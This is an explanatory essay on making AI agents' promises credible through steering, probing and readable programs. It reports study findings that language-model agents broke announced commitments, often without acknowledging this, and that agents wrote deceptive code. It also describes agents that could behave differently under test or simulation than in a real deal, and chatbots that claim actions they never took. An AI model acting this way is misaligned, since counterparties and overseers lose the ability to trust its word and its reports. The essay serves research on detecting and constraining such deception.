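# Can steering or reading an AI agent's cooperative disposition make its commitments verifiable?

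## Why a promise from an AI agent is hard to believe

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that acts for a person or a company by searching, writing messages, spending money and agreeing to terms. Increasingly, the other party is also an agent. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals, and *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) describes a new layer of the economy forming in which agents trade too fast and in too great a number for people to supervise directly. Deals depend on promises, and a promise does little good unless the other side has reason to believe it. One proposal is to look for that reason inside the model. A developer would set or measure the agent's disposition, meaning its lasting tendency to act in a certain way across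 situations (such as how cooperative, honest or aggressive it is), and then show the result to the other side.

*Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) describes a near future in which a buyer's agent and a seller's agent haggle over a used bicycle without their owners' involvement. Before it lets its own agents do this, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is consulting law firms on how to defend a client without crushing the other party. Suppose the two agents settle on a price and agree that, on the same evening, the seller's agent will book a courier and the buyer's agent will send the money. Both owners gain if both agents do their part, but the seller gains more if the money arrives and no courier comes, and the buyer gains more if the bicycle arrives and no money is sent. Each agent's promise is therefore hard to believe, especially since neither agent can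 see what the other has done until it is too late, no platform mediates the sale, and they will not deal with each other again.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and cheap talk

Game theorists know this situation as the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting (here, breaking the deal), yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The name comes from a story about two arrested accomplices, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) finds the same structure in a plain swap of two caps. The usual payoffs are these, with the row agent's payoff first:

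| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters: T = 5 for the temptation to defect against a cooperator, R = 3 for the reward of mutual cooperation, P = 1 for the punishment of mutual defection, and S = 0 for the "sucker" who cooperates alone. The order T > R > P > S makes the game a dilemma. Defecting is better whatever the other agent does, because it earns 5 instead of 3 if the other agent cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other agent defects. Two agents that both reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

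Now suppose the seller's agent writes that it will certainly ship tonight. The message doesn't change the payoffs in the table. At most, it changes the buyer's agent's estimate of the probability, q, that the seller will cooperate. Given that estimate, the buyer's agent earns 3q on average by cooperating and 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, by defecting. Defecting therefore earns 1 + q more, so it is the better choice for every q, and its advantage grows as the buyer's agent becomes more confident in the promise.

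Economists call such messages cheap talk because sending one doesn't lower the sender's payoff or bind anyone. Cheap talk can still be useful. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests for when a listener should believe a statement of intent. The statement is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. When two colleagues want to eat together and one names a restaurant, the statement passes both tests. A promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails both. The seller's agent wants the buyer's agent to expect a courier whether or not one is coming, and it gains nothing by booking one.

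People are less ruthless than this. Farrell and Rabin note that players in experiments with moderate stakes often behave as if they would rather cooperate so long as the other does. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), humans played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with an AI partner, and a single exchange of messages beforehand raised cooperation from 49% to 84%. But this effect concerns humans who felt bound by what they had said to a machine, so two agents dealing with each other cannot rely on it. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) lists reliable past behaviour, reputation and repeated play among the things that can make cheap talk credible. All of these need a past record or a future meeting, and an owner can retire an agent with a bad record and start a new one under another name.

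When talk and reputation are not enough, something has to bind the agent. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) treats the inability to make credible promises as a separate cause of failed cooperation, which better information does not fix. Players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, already know everything about the game. A commitment device can help by changing the incentives, as a penalty does, or by removing options, as when an invading army burns its boats. If a device forces the seller's agent to cooperate no matter what, the buyer's agent gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so it defects. If the device instead forces the seller's agent to cooperate if and only if the buyer's agent does, the buyer's agent gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. This kind of conditional commitment needs some way for one agent's action to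 depend on the other's. The theory of program equilibrium studies one such way, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program.

A credible commitment is a stated intention that the other party has good reason to believe the speaker will carry out. It is also verifiable if its credibility rests on something the other party can check rather than on the speaker's word. A shop with forty years of fair dealing makes credible commitments that no customer could verify. A newly launched agent dealing with a stranger has no such history, so making its commitments credible is nearly the same problem as making them verifiable.

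### What models do after an announcement

Language models learn from human writing, so they might keep promises even when breaking them would earn a higher payoff. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on six well-known games. Most of the models were released in 2025, and the nine included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two of the games are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma for larger groups. In the Diner's Dilemma, the players split a restaurant bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. In Public Goods, each player puts up to five tokens into a pool that grows by half before the group shares it out. The other four are the Volunteer's Dilemma (someone must make a sacrifice or everyone suffers), the El Farol Bar (worth visiting only if fewer than half the players go), the Tragedy of the Commons (a lake that collapses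 if the group catches too many fish) and the Weakest Link (the lowest effort in the group sets everyone's reward).

Each model received the rules, its own public announcement and the other players' announcements, then gave its actual choice with a brief reason. The choice was private, and there was no penalty for deviating from the announcement. The experiment covered every distinct combination of announcements for groups of three, four and five players. Each model answered each combination five times, and its most common answer counted as its choice. On average, the models deviated from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. The overall average barely changed with group size.

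In the games closest to the Prisoner's Dilemma, behaviour was more regular than that average suggests. In three-player Public Goods, four models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B) each deviated from their announcements 83% of the time, or five times in six, always in a way that harmed the group. Five of the six possible announcements promise at least one token, so these models broke every promise to contribute and kept their word only when they had announced that they would give nothing. Qwen3-30B broke none of its promises in the same game. In the three-player Diner's Dilemma, five of the nine models broke every promise to order the cheap dish, though each model faced only three such situations.

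Some deviations help the group, however. In one of the study's fishing scenarios, a model has announced a catch of two and the two other players have announced four each. The lake collapses if the total catch exceeds nine, so the announced total of ten would leave everyone with nothing. If the model takes one fish instead of two, it breaks its word but saves the lake and earns a fish. Shi and colleagues therefore sorted deviations by who gains. Models deviated 72.9% of the time when they could help themselves without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when they could help themselves only at the group's expense. The 56.6% is therefore best read as a measure of how loosely an announcement constrains the action that follows, since it would overstate the rate of cheating.

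The study also tested whether the models noticed their deviations, using another model, GPT-5.1, to grade the written reasoning behind 20,428 of them on a five-point scale. In about 54%, the reasoning either never mentioned the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging any departure from it. Another 30% acknowledged the change in neutral terms, such as reconsidering. Only about 16% explicitly mentioned breaking a promise or included strategic reasoning about doing so. Only four of the nine models were unaware in more than half of their deviations if a neutral acknowledgement counts as awareness, but all nine were if awareness requires explicit or strategic language. A missing acknowledgement is weak evidence that a model was unaware, because the prompt asked for brief reasoning and some companies filter what their models' reasoning shows.

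Two features of the design probably raise the rates of broken promises. The rules of every game gave the model the goal of maximising its payout, and the experimenters assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same situations. Shi and colleagues argue that a model willing to drop an assigned commitment would likely drop its own as well. This does not obviously follow, because a person may feel free to ignore a promise someone else made for them, and a model that writes its own announcement can announce what it intends to do.

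A follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), removed this limit by letting agents write their own promises. Five agents played ten rounds of the same six games, and each wrote a private plan, then a public announcement, then chose an action. In groups made up of a single model, GPT-5.2 broke between 15.3% and 96.7% of its announcements depending on the game, Llama-4-Maverick between 10.2% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4.6 between 0% and 61.9%. Where the rates were highest, the private plan had usually stated the deviation in advance. Letting agents make their own promises therefore does not fix the problem, although in some games these promises can be kept much more often than assigned ones. In mixed groups of Claude and GPT agents playing the Diner's Dilemma, nearly all the agents announced the cheap dish in the first round and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round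 their announcements had become reliable, but they still weren't cooperating, because they truthfully announced the expensive dish. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to about 4 on a five-point scale, while their earnings stayed at 2 per round when 3 was available.

### Setting and reading a disposition

If a model's written reasoning often omits that the model is breaking a promise, reading that reasoning gives a counterpart little protection. Shi and colleagues suggest probing the model's internal representations as a natural next step, and the proposal begins with those representations.

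A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which a series of layers then transforms step by step. The intermediate numbers are called activations. The model computes new activations for every piece of text, while its weights are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. Steering and probing both assume that a property such as cooperativeness corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in the space of activations.

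Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its activations while it runs. If h is the list of activations at some layer and v is the vector, the model continues with h + αv in place of h. The steering coefficient α sets how strongly the vector acts, and a negative α pushes the opposite way. One common way to find v is to run the model on examples of cooperation and of defection, average the activations for each set, and subtract the defection average from the cooperation average. Because steering leaves the weights unchanged, it takes little compute, and whoever runs the model can switch it off between one message and the next.

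A probe is a small classifier that reads an agent's activations without changing them. It is trained on labeled activations, for instance from runs in which the agent later defected and runs in which it did not. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The miss rate is the share of agents about to defect that the probe classifies as cooperative, and the false alarm rate is the share of cooperative agents that it flags as defectors. Moving the threshold lowers one rate but raises the other.

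### Whose commitment it is

Steering and probing shift the promise from the agent to the people who control it. When an agent writes "I will ship tonight", it commits itself, but it does not choose its own weights, instructions, tools or steering coefficient. A developer trained the model, and an owner decided how to run it.

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies the simplest case, in which a chatbot says it will remind the user tomorrow, although it cannot run again until the user next writes. The chatbot has no bad intention, but its configuration makes the promise impossible to keep from the moment it is made. Four small open-weight models, given follow-up requests with no tools and no information about their situation, made empty promises or claimed actions they had not performed in 45.9% of responses. A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 4.4%.

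An agent that tells its counterpart "my developer has steered me towards cooperation" is back to cheap talk, since an agent built to cheat can produce the same sentence. The commitment that could carry weight is the owner's: to run this model, with this vector at this strength, until the deal is done. And the owner faces the same payoffs as before. The best outcome for a dishonest seller is to display a cooperative agent and run a different one. (Contracts and escrow avoid the question by binding the action and leaving the disposition alone.)

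### What has to hold

For a disposition to make a promise verifiable, five things have to be true together.

1. **Someone can set the disposition, or read it.** Adding the vector has to change what the agent does, and not merely how friendly it sounds. A probe has to catch agents that are about to defect without flagging too many honest ones.

2. **The disposition governs the action at stake.** In *When Agents Lie*, Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in the Weakest Link and broke 61.9% of them in the Volunteer's Dilemma. In the earlier study DeepSeek-v3.2 kept every promise to order the cheap dish with three diners and broke every one with five. Those are a handful of cases, but they make it risky to measure cooperativeness in one game and rely on it in another, let alone in the sale of a bicycle.

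3. **It lasts until the action.** The agent has to be running when the time comes, with the same weights and the same steering, and whatever it has read in the meantime must not have changed its behaviour.

4. **The counterpart can check that it belongs to the agent it faces.** *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) sets out ways to verify that an agent really ran the model it declared, among them secure hardware and running the model again on the recorded inputs. Knowing which model ran still leaves open how its owner steered it.

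5. **The agent is not left open to exploitation.** An agent that visibly cooperates with everyone earns 0 against any defector who looks. Something like this happened to Llama-4-Maverick in *When Agents Lie*, where it tended to take the others' announcements at face value. Placed alone among four Claude agents in the Diner's Dilemma, it earned 0.02 per round while they earned 2.62, and letting it announce last, after hearing everyone else, made its position slightly worse. A disposition worth showing to a stranger would therefore have to be conditional, cooperating with agents that will cooperate in return, which means that the agent must be able to tell which ones those are.

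## How agents that can read each other's programs come to cooperate

If an agent could read the rule by which others decide, it could tell which of them will cooperate in return. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) applies this idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player submits a computer program. A computer then runs both programs, gives each one the text of the other as input, and takes their outputs as the players' moves. The players choose programs instead of choosing moves directly, and a program's move can depend on the text of the other program.

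### The program that cooperates with its copy

A program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read, a point Tennenholtz takes from John von Neumann's early work on computers. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, he proposes a one-line program that cooperates if the other program's text is the same as its own and otherwise defects.

Suppose the two owners in the bicycle sale both submit this program. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each owner gets 3. If the seller submits anything else, the texts differ, the buyer's program defects, and the seller can get at most 1. The same is true for the buyer, so neither owner can gain by changing only their own program. The pair is therefore an equilibrium, and it holds in a single game between strangers.

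In the ordinary game, defecting was better because the seller's move had no effect on the buyer's. Here, a seller who wants to defect has to submit a different text, and the buyer's program reads that text before it moves. The submitted program makes the seller's move, so the seller can't depart from it as it could from an announcement. This only works if the computer runs the program that the other side has read, which Tennenholtz assumes.

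The same device can support many other outcomes. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because a player facing a defector can also defect. Tennenholtz proves that program equilibria can produce any combination of average payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their moves independently (possibly at random), provided that everyone gets at least their threat point. All the players submit the same program text, which lists a move for each of them and a punishment for anyone whose program differs. Economists call such results folk theorems, and the older ones require the players to meet repeatedly.

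Cooperation is only one of the outcomes the theorem allows. If both sides submit a text that has the seller always cooperate and the buyer cooperate half the time, the seller averages 1.5 and the buyer 4. This is also an equilibrium, because either side would get at most 1 by submitting something else. Mutual defection is another equilibrium. Readable programs can therefore keep a deal stable once both sides have settled on a text, but they don't determine which deal the two sides choose.

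Exact matching is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a code comment, which doesn't change what a program does but is enough to make two such programs defect against each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes the same result when someone from a different community writes a slightly different version of the program. Two companies that build their agents separately will not produce the same text by accident, and even if they did, the next software update would break the match.

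### Programs that look for a proof

One fix is to make the program respond to what the other program does rather than how it is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a time-limited version called DUPOC, or "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". DUPOC searches every string of up to k characters for a valid proof that the opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

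When two DUPOCs meet, both cooperate for large enough k. This is hard to guess because each cooperates only if it first proves that the other will, which seems circular. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that the proof search would fail and both programs would defect.

The reason is Löb's theorem, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) introduces as a strengthening of the self-reference behind Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose a formal system can prove, about some statement, that if the statement has a proof then it is true. Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove the statement itself. "Both programs cooperate" is a statement of this kind, because a proof of it would make both programs cooperate. In outline, the argument goes like this:

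1. Build a sentence, Ψ, that means "if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate". Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has one. Combining this with Ψ itself gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. Each program is searching for a proof of exactly this, so each finds it, and both cooperate.
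4. Steps 2 and 3 have shown that if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. But that is what Ψ means, so they amount to a proof of Ψ. Ψ therefore does have a proof, and both programs cooperate.

The full argument also has to keep every proof within the limit of k characters, which is why k must be large.

DUPOC can never be exploited by a program that defects, because it cooperates only when it has proved that the other program will cooperate. The other program doesn't have to be a copy of DUPOC or even use the same programming language. DUPOC also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, so it earns 3 when it could have earned 5 by defecting. PrudentBot, another program from Barasz and colleagues, defects against those programs.

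The reverse of DUPOC is CUPOD, "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection". Although CUPOD cooperates by default, two CUPODs defect against each other. A proof that they will defect would make them defect, so by the same theorem such a proof exists, and they find it. Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first adopt the stricter rule, DUPOC. The same seems to apply to an agent whose owner is about to open it to inspection.

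Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled the question in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in DUPOC gives CUPOD, and the same swap turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length. It follows that a program and its swapped version always make opposite moves against each other. Since no opponent can exploit DUPOC, it must be the one that defects. They also wrote out the theory, including the proof that two DUPOCs cooperate, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

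The main drawback is that searching all strings in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order, so a program that tries a likely proof first could finish in a fraction of a second. But this helps only when a short proof exists. They note that DUPOC does not cooperate with an opponent whose "spaghetti code" it can't analyse, even if that opponent would have cooperated.

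### Programs that run each other

The other repair does not use proofs. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that predicts its opponent's move by running the opponent's program. If two programs always did this, neither would finish, because each would run the other running it, and so on. To avoid this, Oesterheld's program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the move that program makes.

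If ε = 0.1 and both owners in the bicycle sale submit this program, the seller's program cooperates at once one time in ten. The other nine times, it simulates the buyer's program, which also cooperates at once one time in ten and otherwise simulates the seller's. Eventually a program in this chain cooperates at once. The program that simulated it copies that move, as does each program above, back to the real one. Both real programs therefore cooperate with certainty. The chain contains nine simulations on average, and about one chain in 200 contains fifty or more.

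If the buyer submits some other program, it cooperates with some probability p against the seller's. The seller's program cooperates outright with probability 0.1 and otherwise copies a simulated move, so it cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9p. With the standard payoffs, the buyer earns 1.4 + 2.5p − 0.9p² on average.

| Buyer's program cooperates | Seller's program cooperates | Buyer's average payoff |
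|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 3.00 |
| Half the time | 55% | 2.43 |
| Never | 10% | 1.40 |

The buyer's payoff keeps rising until p = 1, so the buyer does best by always cooperating, and the pair of programs is an equilibrium. However, a pure defector exploits the seller one time in ten, which lowers the seller's average payoff from 1 to 0.9. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chains longer. If ε is above one third, the equilibrium fails for these payoffs, because the seller's program cooperates so often regardless of what the buyer does that the buyer gains by defecting occasionally.

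Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. This program copies a simulated move instead, so the game need only be played once. The two programs can use different values of ε, since any draw that comes up "cooperate" ends the chain. They can also be of different types. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) pairs the simulating program with one that searches for proofs, and these cooperate too. The second program cooperates if it proves that the first will, and the first copies it, so the proof is again self-fulfilling.

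With three players, the method may never finish running. Each program has to simulate two others, so with ε = 0.1 every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. This recovers nearly all of Tennenholtz's folk theorem. They also prove that without shared randomness, no simulating program can recover all of it.

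### When the program is a neural network

An agent built on a language model is also a program, and a counterpart could in principle read the file that holds its weights. But nobody can find the agent's rule by reading that file. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, describe a network's weights as a long, unstructured list of numbers, and different lists can produce the same behaviour. Even finding that the other agent's weights match its own tells a counterpart little, because two agents with identical weights might both defect. Tennenholtz's program avoids this problem because its one line of code makes it cooperate with its copy.

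Proofs are no easier. Anyone who holds the weights can run the network on a single input and see the output, but a useful proof would have to cover inputs nobody has run, including every message that might reach the agent before the deal closes. Cooper and colleagues think that proving things about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. A DUPOC facing such an agent finds no proof and defects, however cooperative the agent is.

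Simulation looks more promising, because it treats the opponent as a black box. To simulate a language-model agent, a counterpart would need its weights, its instructions and whatever its tools will return. The simulated agent would also have to behave as the real one will. The theory satisfies this condition by construction, since a program receives the same kind of input whether or not it is being simulated and cannot tell the difference. A language-model agent that can tell when it is being simulated could cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real transaction.

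In a model by Duclaux and colleagues, each program receives a belief about its opponent, which can be exact, vague or uninformative. A player has undetectable deviations if it can always swap in a program that looks the same to the other side but makes whatever move the player wants. If both players can do this, and neither randomises over programs, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection, no matter how much else the two sides know about each other. In one of their examples, a buyer has only seen how a seller's agent responds to a set of test inputs, so the seller can change the agent's behaviour on every other input without the buyer noticing. Tests can therefore deter cheating only where the agent can't tell the real occasion from a test.

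Short of that extreme, partial information helps. In Duclaux and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both how much cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and how much emerged in evolving populations. They see this as a problem because they are concerned with AI systems whose job is to check one another. If those systems cooperate, the check fails, so a developer may want to limit what they can learn about each other.

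Researchers disagree about whether neural networks could become transparent to one another. Leskelä doubts it in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, an analysis for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between advanced AI systems. Early writers on the subject tended to assume that advanced AI would have a clean design with its goals in a compact form. Progress has instead come from training ever larger networks, which may stay as opaque to each other as human brains are. Researchers still can't explain most of what a worm with 302 neurons does, even with a map of its connections. Systems from different developers may also have less in common than any two humans, who share an evolutionary history.

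Leskelä adds two ways an agent could cheat despite a good inspection. It could secretly change something in its surroundings that will matter later, then make itself fully readable. And if it is more capable than the other agent, or just knows the other's blind spots, it may be able to hide its intentions even while the other reads it. Leskelä allows that this could change. If transparency brings more trade, capable systems would have a reason to redesign themselves to be readable, so later generations might be good at commitment even if the first are poor at it.

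The opposing view is that inspecting a network may be easier than hiding an intention in it. The inspector has every weight, whereas the map of the worm shows only which neurons connect, not how strongly. The inspector can also copy the network and test the copies in any number of invented situations, including ones in which betrayal would benefit it. If the owner has publicly committed to using that exact network, they can't swap it for another later.

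This reply is strongest where the inspector looks inside the network as it runs. Without that, the invented situations are just more tests, which an agent defeats if it recognises them. Inspecting the network also misses Leskelä's first kind of cheating, which takes place outside it. Beyond that, both sides are largely guessing, and it will take experiments to find out how well anyone can read an intention from activations.

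### Language models as readers and writers of strategies

Lin and colleagues propose a way for agents to read each other's strategies even if nobody can read their weights. Each agent writes its strategy as ordinary source code and uses a language model to interpret the other side's code. Before language models, this kind of reading worked badly. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes an open tournament in 2013 in which programs received each other's source code. Attempts to analyse the code failed so badly that the top three entries ignored it and played at random.

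Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether models can do better. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked twelve models to predict, from the code alone, whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 87.6% of its predictions correct. When they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, it still got 84.2% right, so it was evidently following the logic and not just recognising famous strategies by name. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance.

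These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher. But the test was easier than a real deal in one respect, because nobody wrote those strategies to fool a reader. An error rate of one in eight on honest code is a poor basis for trusting code from a stranger who may gain by misleading you.

In a second experiment, agents running on the open-weight model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. In each of a match's ten stages, both agents wrote a program and the two programs played ten rounds. Each agent could then study its opponent's code before writing its next program. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the agents told to deceive made much use of feints, meaning code written mainly to mislead its reader. These agents did not substantially outscore their opponents.

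The researchers then modelled how the mix of agents would change as the more successful types became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable. In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid and hurt each other by taking the wrong colour, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix.

It is not clear how much of the cooperation came from reading code. The programs inspected their opponents' code much less after the first stage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's past moves. These strategies worked because each program played ten rounds in a row, but they would not help in a single exchange of a bicycle for money.

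In Glass's experiment, each strategy is a short document in plain English rather than code. One player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally with the other or keeps them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' documents and decides which choice the dictator's strategy implies for that recipient. Each of the nine strategies acts as dictator towards all nine, including itself, which makes 81 decisions. Payoffs rise with the amount received, but each extra unit adds less than the one before, so receiving a share adds about five times as much to a player's payoff as giving one takes away.

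| Strategy | Rule | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the recipient would share with this strategy | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, except those that are too generous | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Treat the recipient as it would treat someone who always shares | 57.65 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Never share | 40.43 |

The other four strategies, all conditional in some way, scored between 52.9 and 56.3. Conditional cooperation therefore did better than either extreme, even without repeated play.

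Models can interpret plain English differently, so Glass had two more models judge the same 81 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original decision in 79 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78. All the disagreements were over borderline questions, such as whether a strategy counts as too generous. Having a model interpret the documents is much more robust than exact matching, since rewording a document would rarely change how a model reads it. But a strategy gains much more from receiving a share than it loses by giving one, so it loses far more when others misread it as selfish than when it misreads another strategy.

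When two Mirrors meet in the tournament, each shares only if the other does, so mutual sharing and mutual taking are equally consistent with their text. The judge chose sharing, and Glass attributes this to the judge, not the strategies. Logic guarantees cooperation for DUPOC, and the random draw guarantees it for Oesterheld's program, but nothing guarantees it for Mirror. Cooperation coalition and Chivalry took from each other every time, because one punishes overly generous agents and the other defends them. Two conditionally cooperative agents can thus fail to cooperate because they disagree about how to treat a third agent.

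### From a rule to a disposition

In Glass's game, the judge carries out whatever the document implies, so a strategy can't write one thing and do another. An agent that publishes a document and then acts for itself can, so its document is again non-binding. An owner could prevent this by having a short program carry out the deal, but then the model's disposition would have no effect on whether the deal is kept.

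Relying on a language model's cooperative disposition is harder than relying on DUPOC's code, where a counterpart can point to the line that makes the program cooperate. Because the model has no such line, the counterpart has to infer what it will do from evidence such as its behaviour in a thousand earlier games, the vector its owner added or the output of a probe. None of this evidence covers the new situation exactly, and some of the counterpart's inferences will be wrong.

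## Cooperating on an imperfect signal about the other agent

People also have to judge one another's dispositions from uncertain evidence, and the economist Robert Frank argued that such evidence can be good enough to support cooperation. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, gives the example of blushing, which may reveal a lie and embarrass the liar, but a reputation for blushing is a great advantage where trust matters. Many useful deals fail because they require people to commit to actions that will look unattractive when the time comes, and a conscience can bind people to those actions. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, summarises how this works in Frank's later book. Guilt restrains people who would gain from cheating, and anger drives people to punish cheats even when doing so leaves them worse off.

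Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, illustrate the argument with a trust game. One player has 3 euros and can keep them or send them to a second player, in whose hands they double to 6. The second player then sends back 0, 2, 4 or 6 euros. A selfish second player would send back nothing, so the first player keeps the money and they end with 3 and 0. Now suppose the second player would feel bad about keeping everything and would return 4, and the first player knows this. The money goes across, and they end with 4 and 2. Returning the money costs the second player 4 euros, but being someone who returns it earns them 2. (Commitment doesn't always help both sides. A person whose anger makes them reject any unequal split will get better offers at the other person's expense.)

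A conscience benefits its owner in this way only if others can detect it. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, attribute the success of committed people in Frank's model to their ability to commit and to identify each other. The model's signals are imperfect, but they let trustworthy people pair up more often than they would by chance. Wang and Wu also report later work which found that only outcomes that are efficient for the pair survive when people can see each other's preferences perfectly, and that self-interest wins when they can't see them at all.

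For an AI agent, the conscience would be a disposition that training or steering supplies, and the blush would be any sign of it that a counterpart can read, such as the output of a probe. The bicycle sale is harder than the trust game because both agents act at once, so each must be disposed to cooperate and must recognise that disposition in the other.

### How accurate the reading has to be

Suppose every agent in a large population reads its counterpart before a deal and cooperates only if the reading comes out as cooperative. Call these agents checkers. Their readings have a false alarm rate f (cooperators flagged) and a miss rate m (defectors passed). When two checkers meet and their errors are independent, there are four possible outcomes:

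| This agent reads the other as | The other reads this agent as | Probability | This agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Cooperative | (1 − f)² | R |
| Cooperative | Defector | f(1 − f) | S |
| Defector | Cooperative | f(1 − f) | T |
| Defector | Defector | f² | P |

A checker among checkers therefore averages (1 − f)²R + f(1 − f)(S + T) + f²P. A defector that enters this population gets T whenever a checker misses it and P whenever a checker catches it, for an average of mT + (1 − m)P. The population resists defectors as long as

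(1 − f)²R + f(1 − f)(S + T) + f²P > mT + (1 − m)P.

With no false alarms and the standard payoffs, this condition becomes 3 > 1 + 4m, so the miss rate m has to be below 0.5. A reading could therefore miss almost half of all defectors and still deter them. The maximum miss rate falls as the gain from defecting rises. If T is 101 instead of 5, the condition becomes 3 > 1 + 100m, and m has to be below 0.02. In general, without false alarms, m must be below (R − P)/(T − P).

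If T is 101 and S stays at 0, false alarms raise the checkers' average, because two agents receive a total of 101 when exactly one of them defects and only 6 when both cooperate. In most real frauds, though, the cheat's gain is the victim's loss. If a cheat takes 100 from the victim, T is 101 and S is −99, and the condition simplifies to m < (1 − f)²/50. With the standard payoffs, the condition is m < (1 − f)(2 + f)/4.

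| False alarm rate | Highest tolerable miss rate, standard payoffs | Highest tolerable miss rate, T = 101 and S = −99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 47% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 44% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 31% | 0.5% |

How accurate a probe must be therefore depends on what the agents are trading. A probe that misses 10% of defectors would be good enough for small favours, but it would encourage fraud in the sale of anything valuable.

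Good readings also can't get cooperation started. In a population of defectors, a lone checker earns 1 from each defector it catches and 0 from each one it misses, for an average of 1 − m, while the defectors earn 1 from each other. Even with perfect readings, the checker would only match their earnings, so universal defection is also stable.

Checkers do better than defectors once there are enough of them to meet each other regularly. With the standard payoffs and both error rates at 10%, they need to make up about 6% of the population. If the miss rate is 40%, they need 58%. In the high-stakes version, checkers have to be in the majority even with a miss rate of 1% and no false alarms. These figures assume that agents meet at random. If checkers can seek each other out, as trustworthy people do in Frank's model, a much smaller group can sustain itself.

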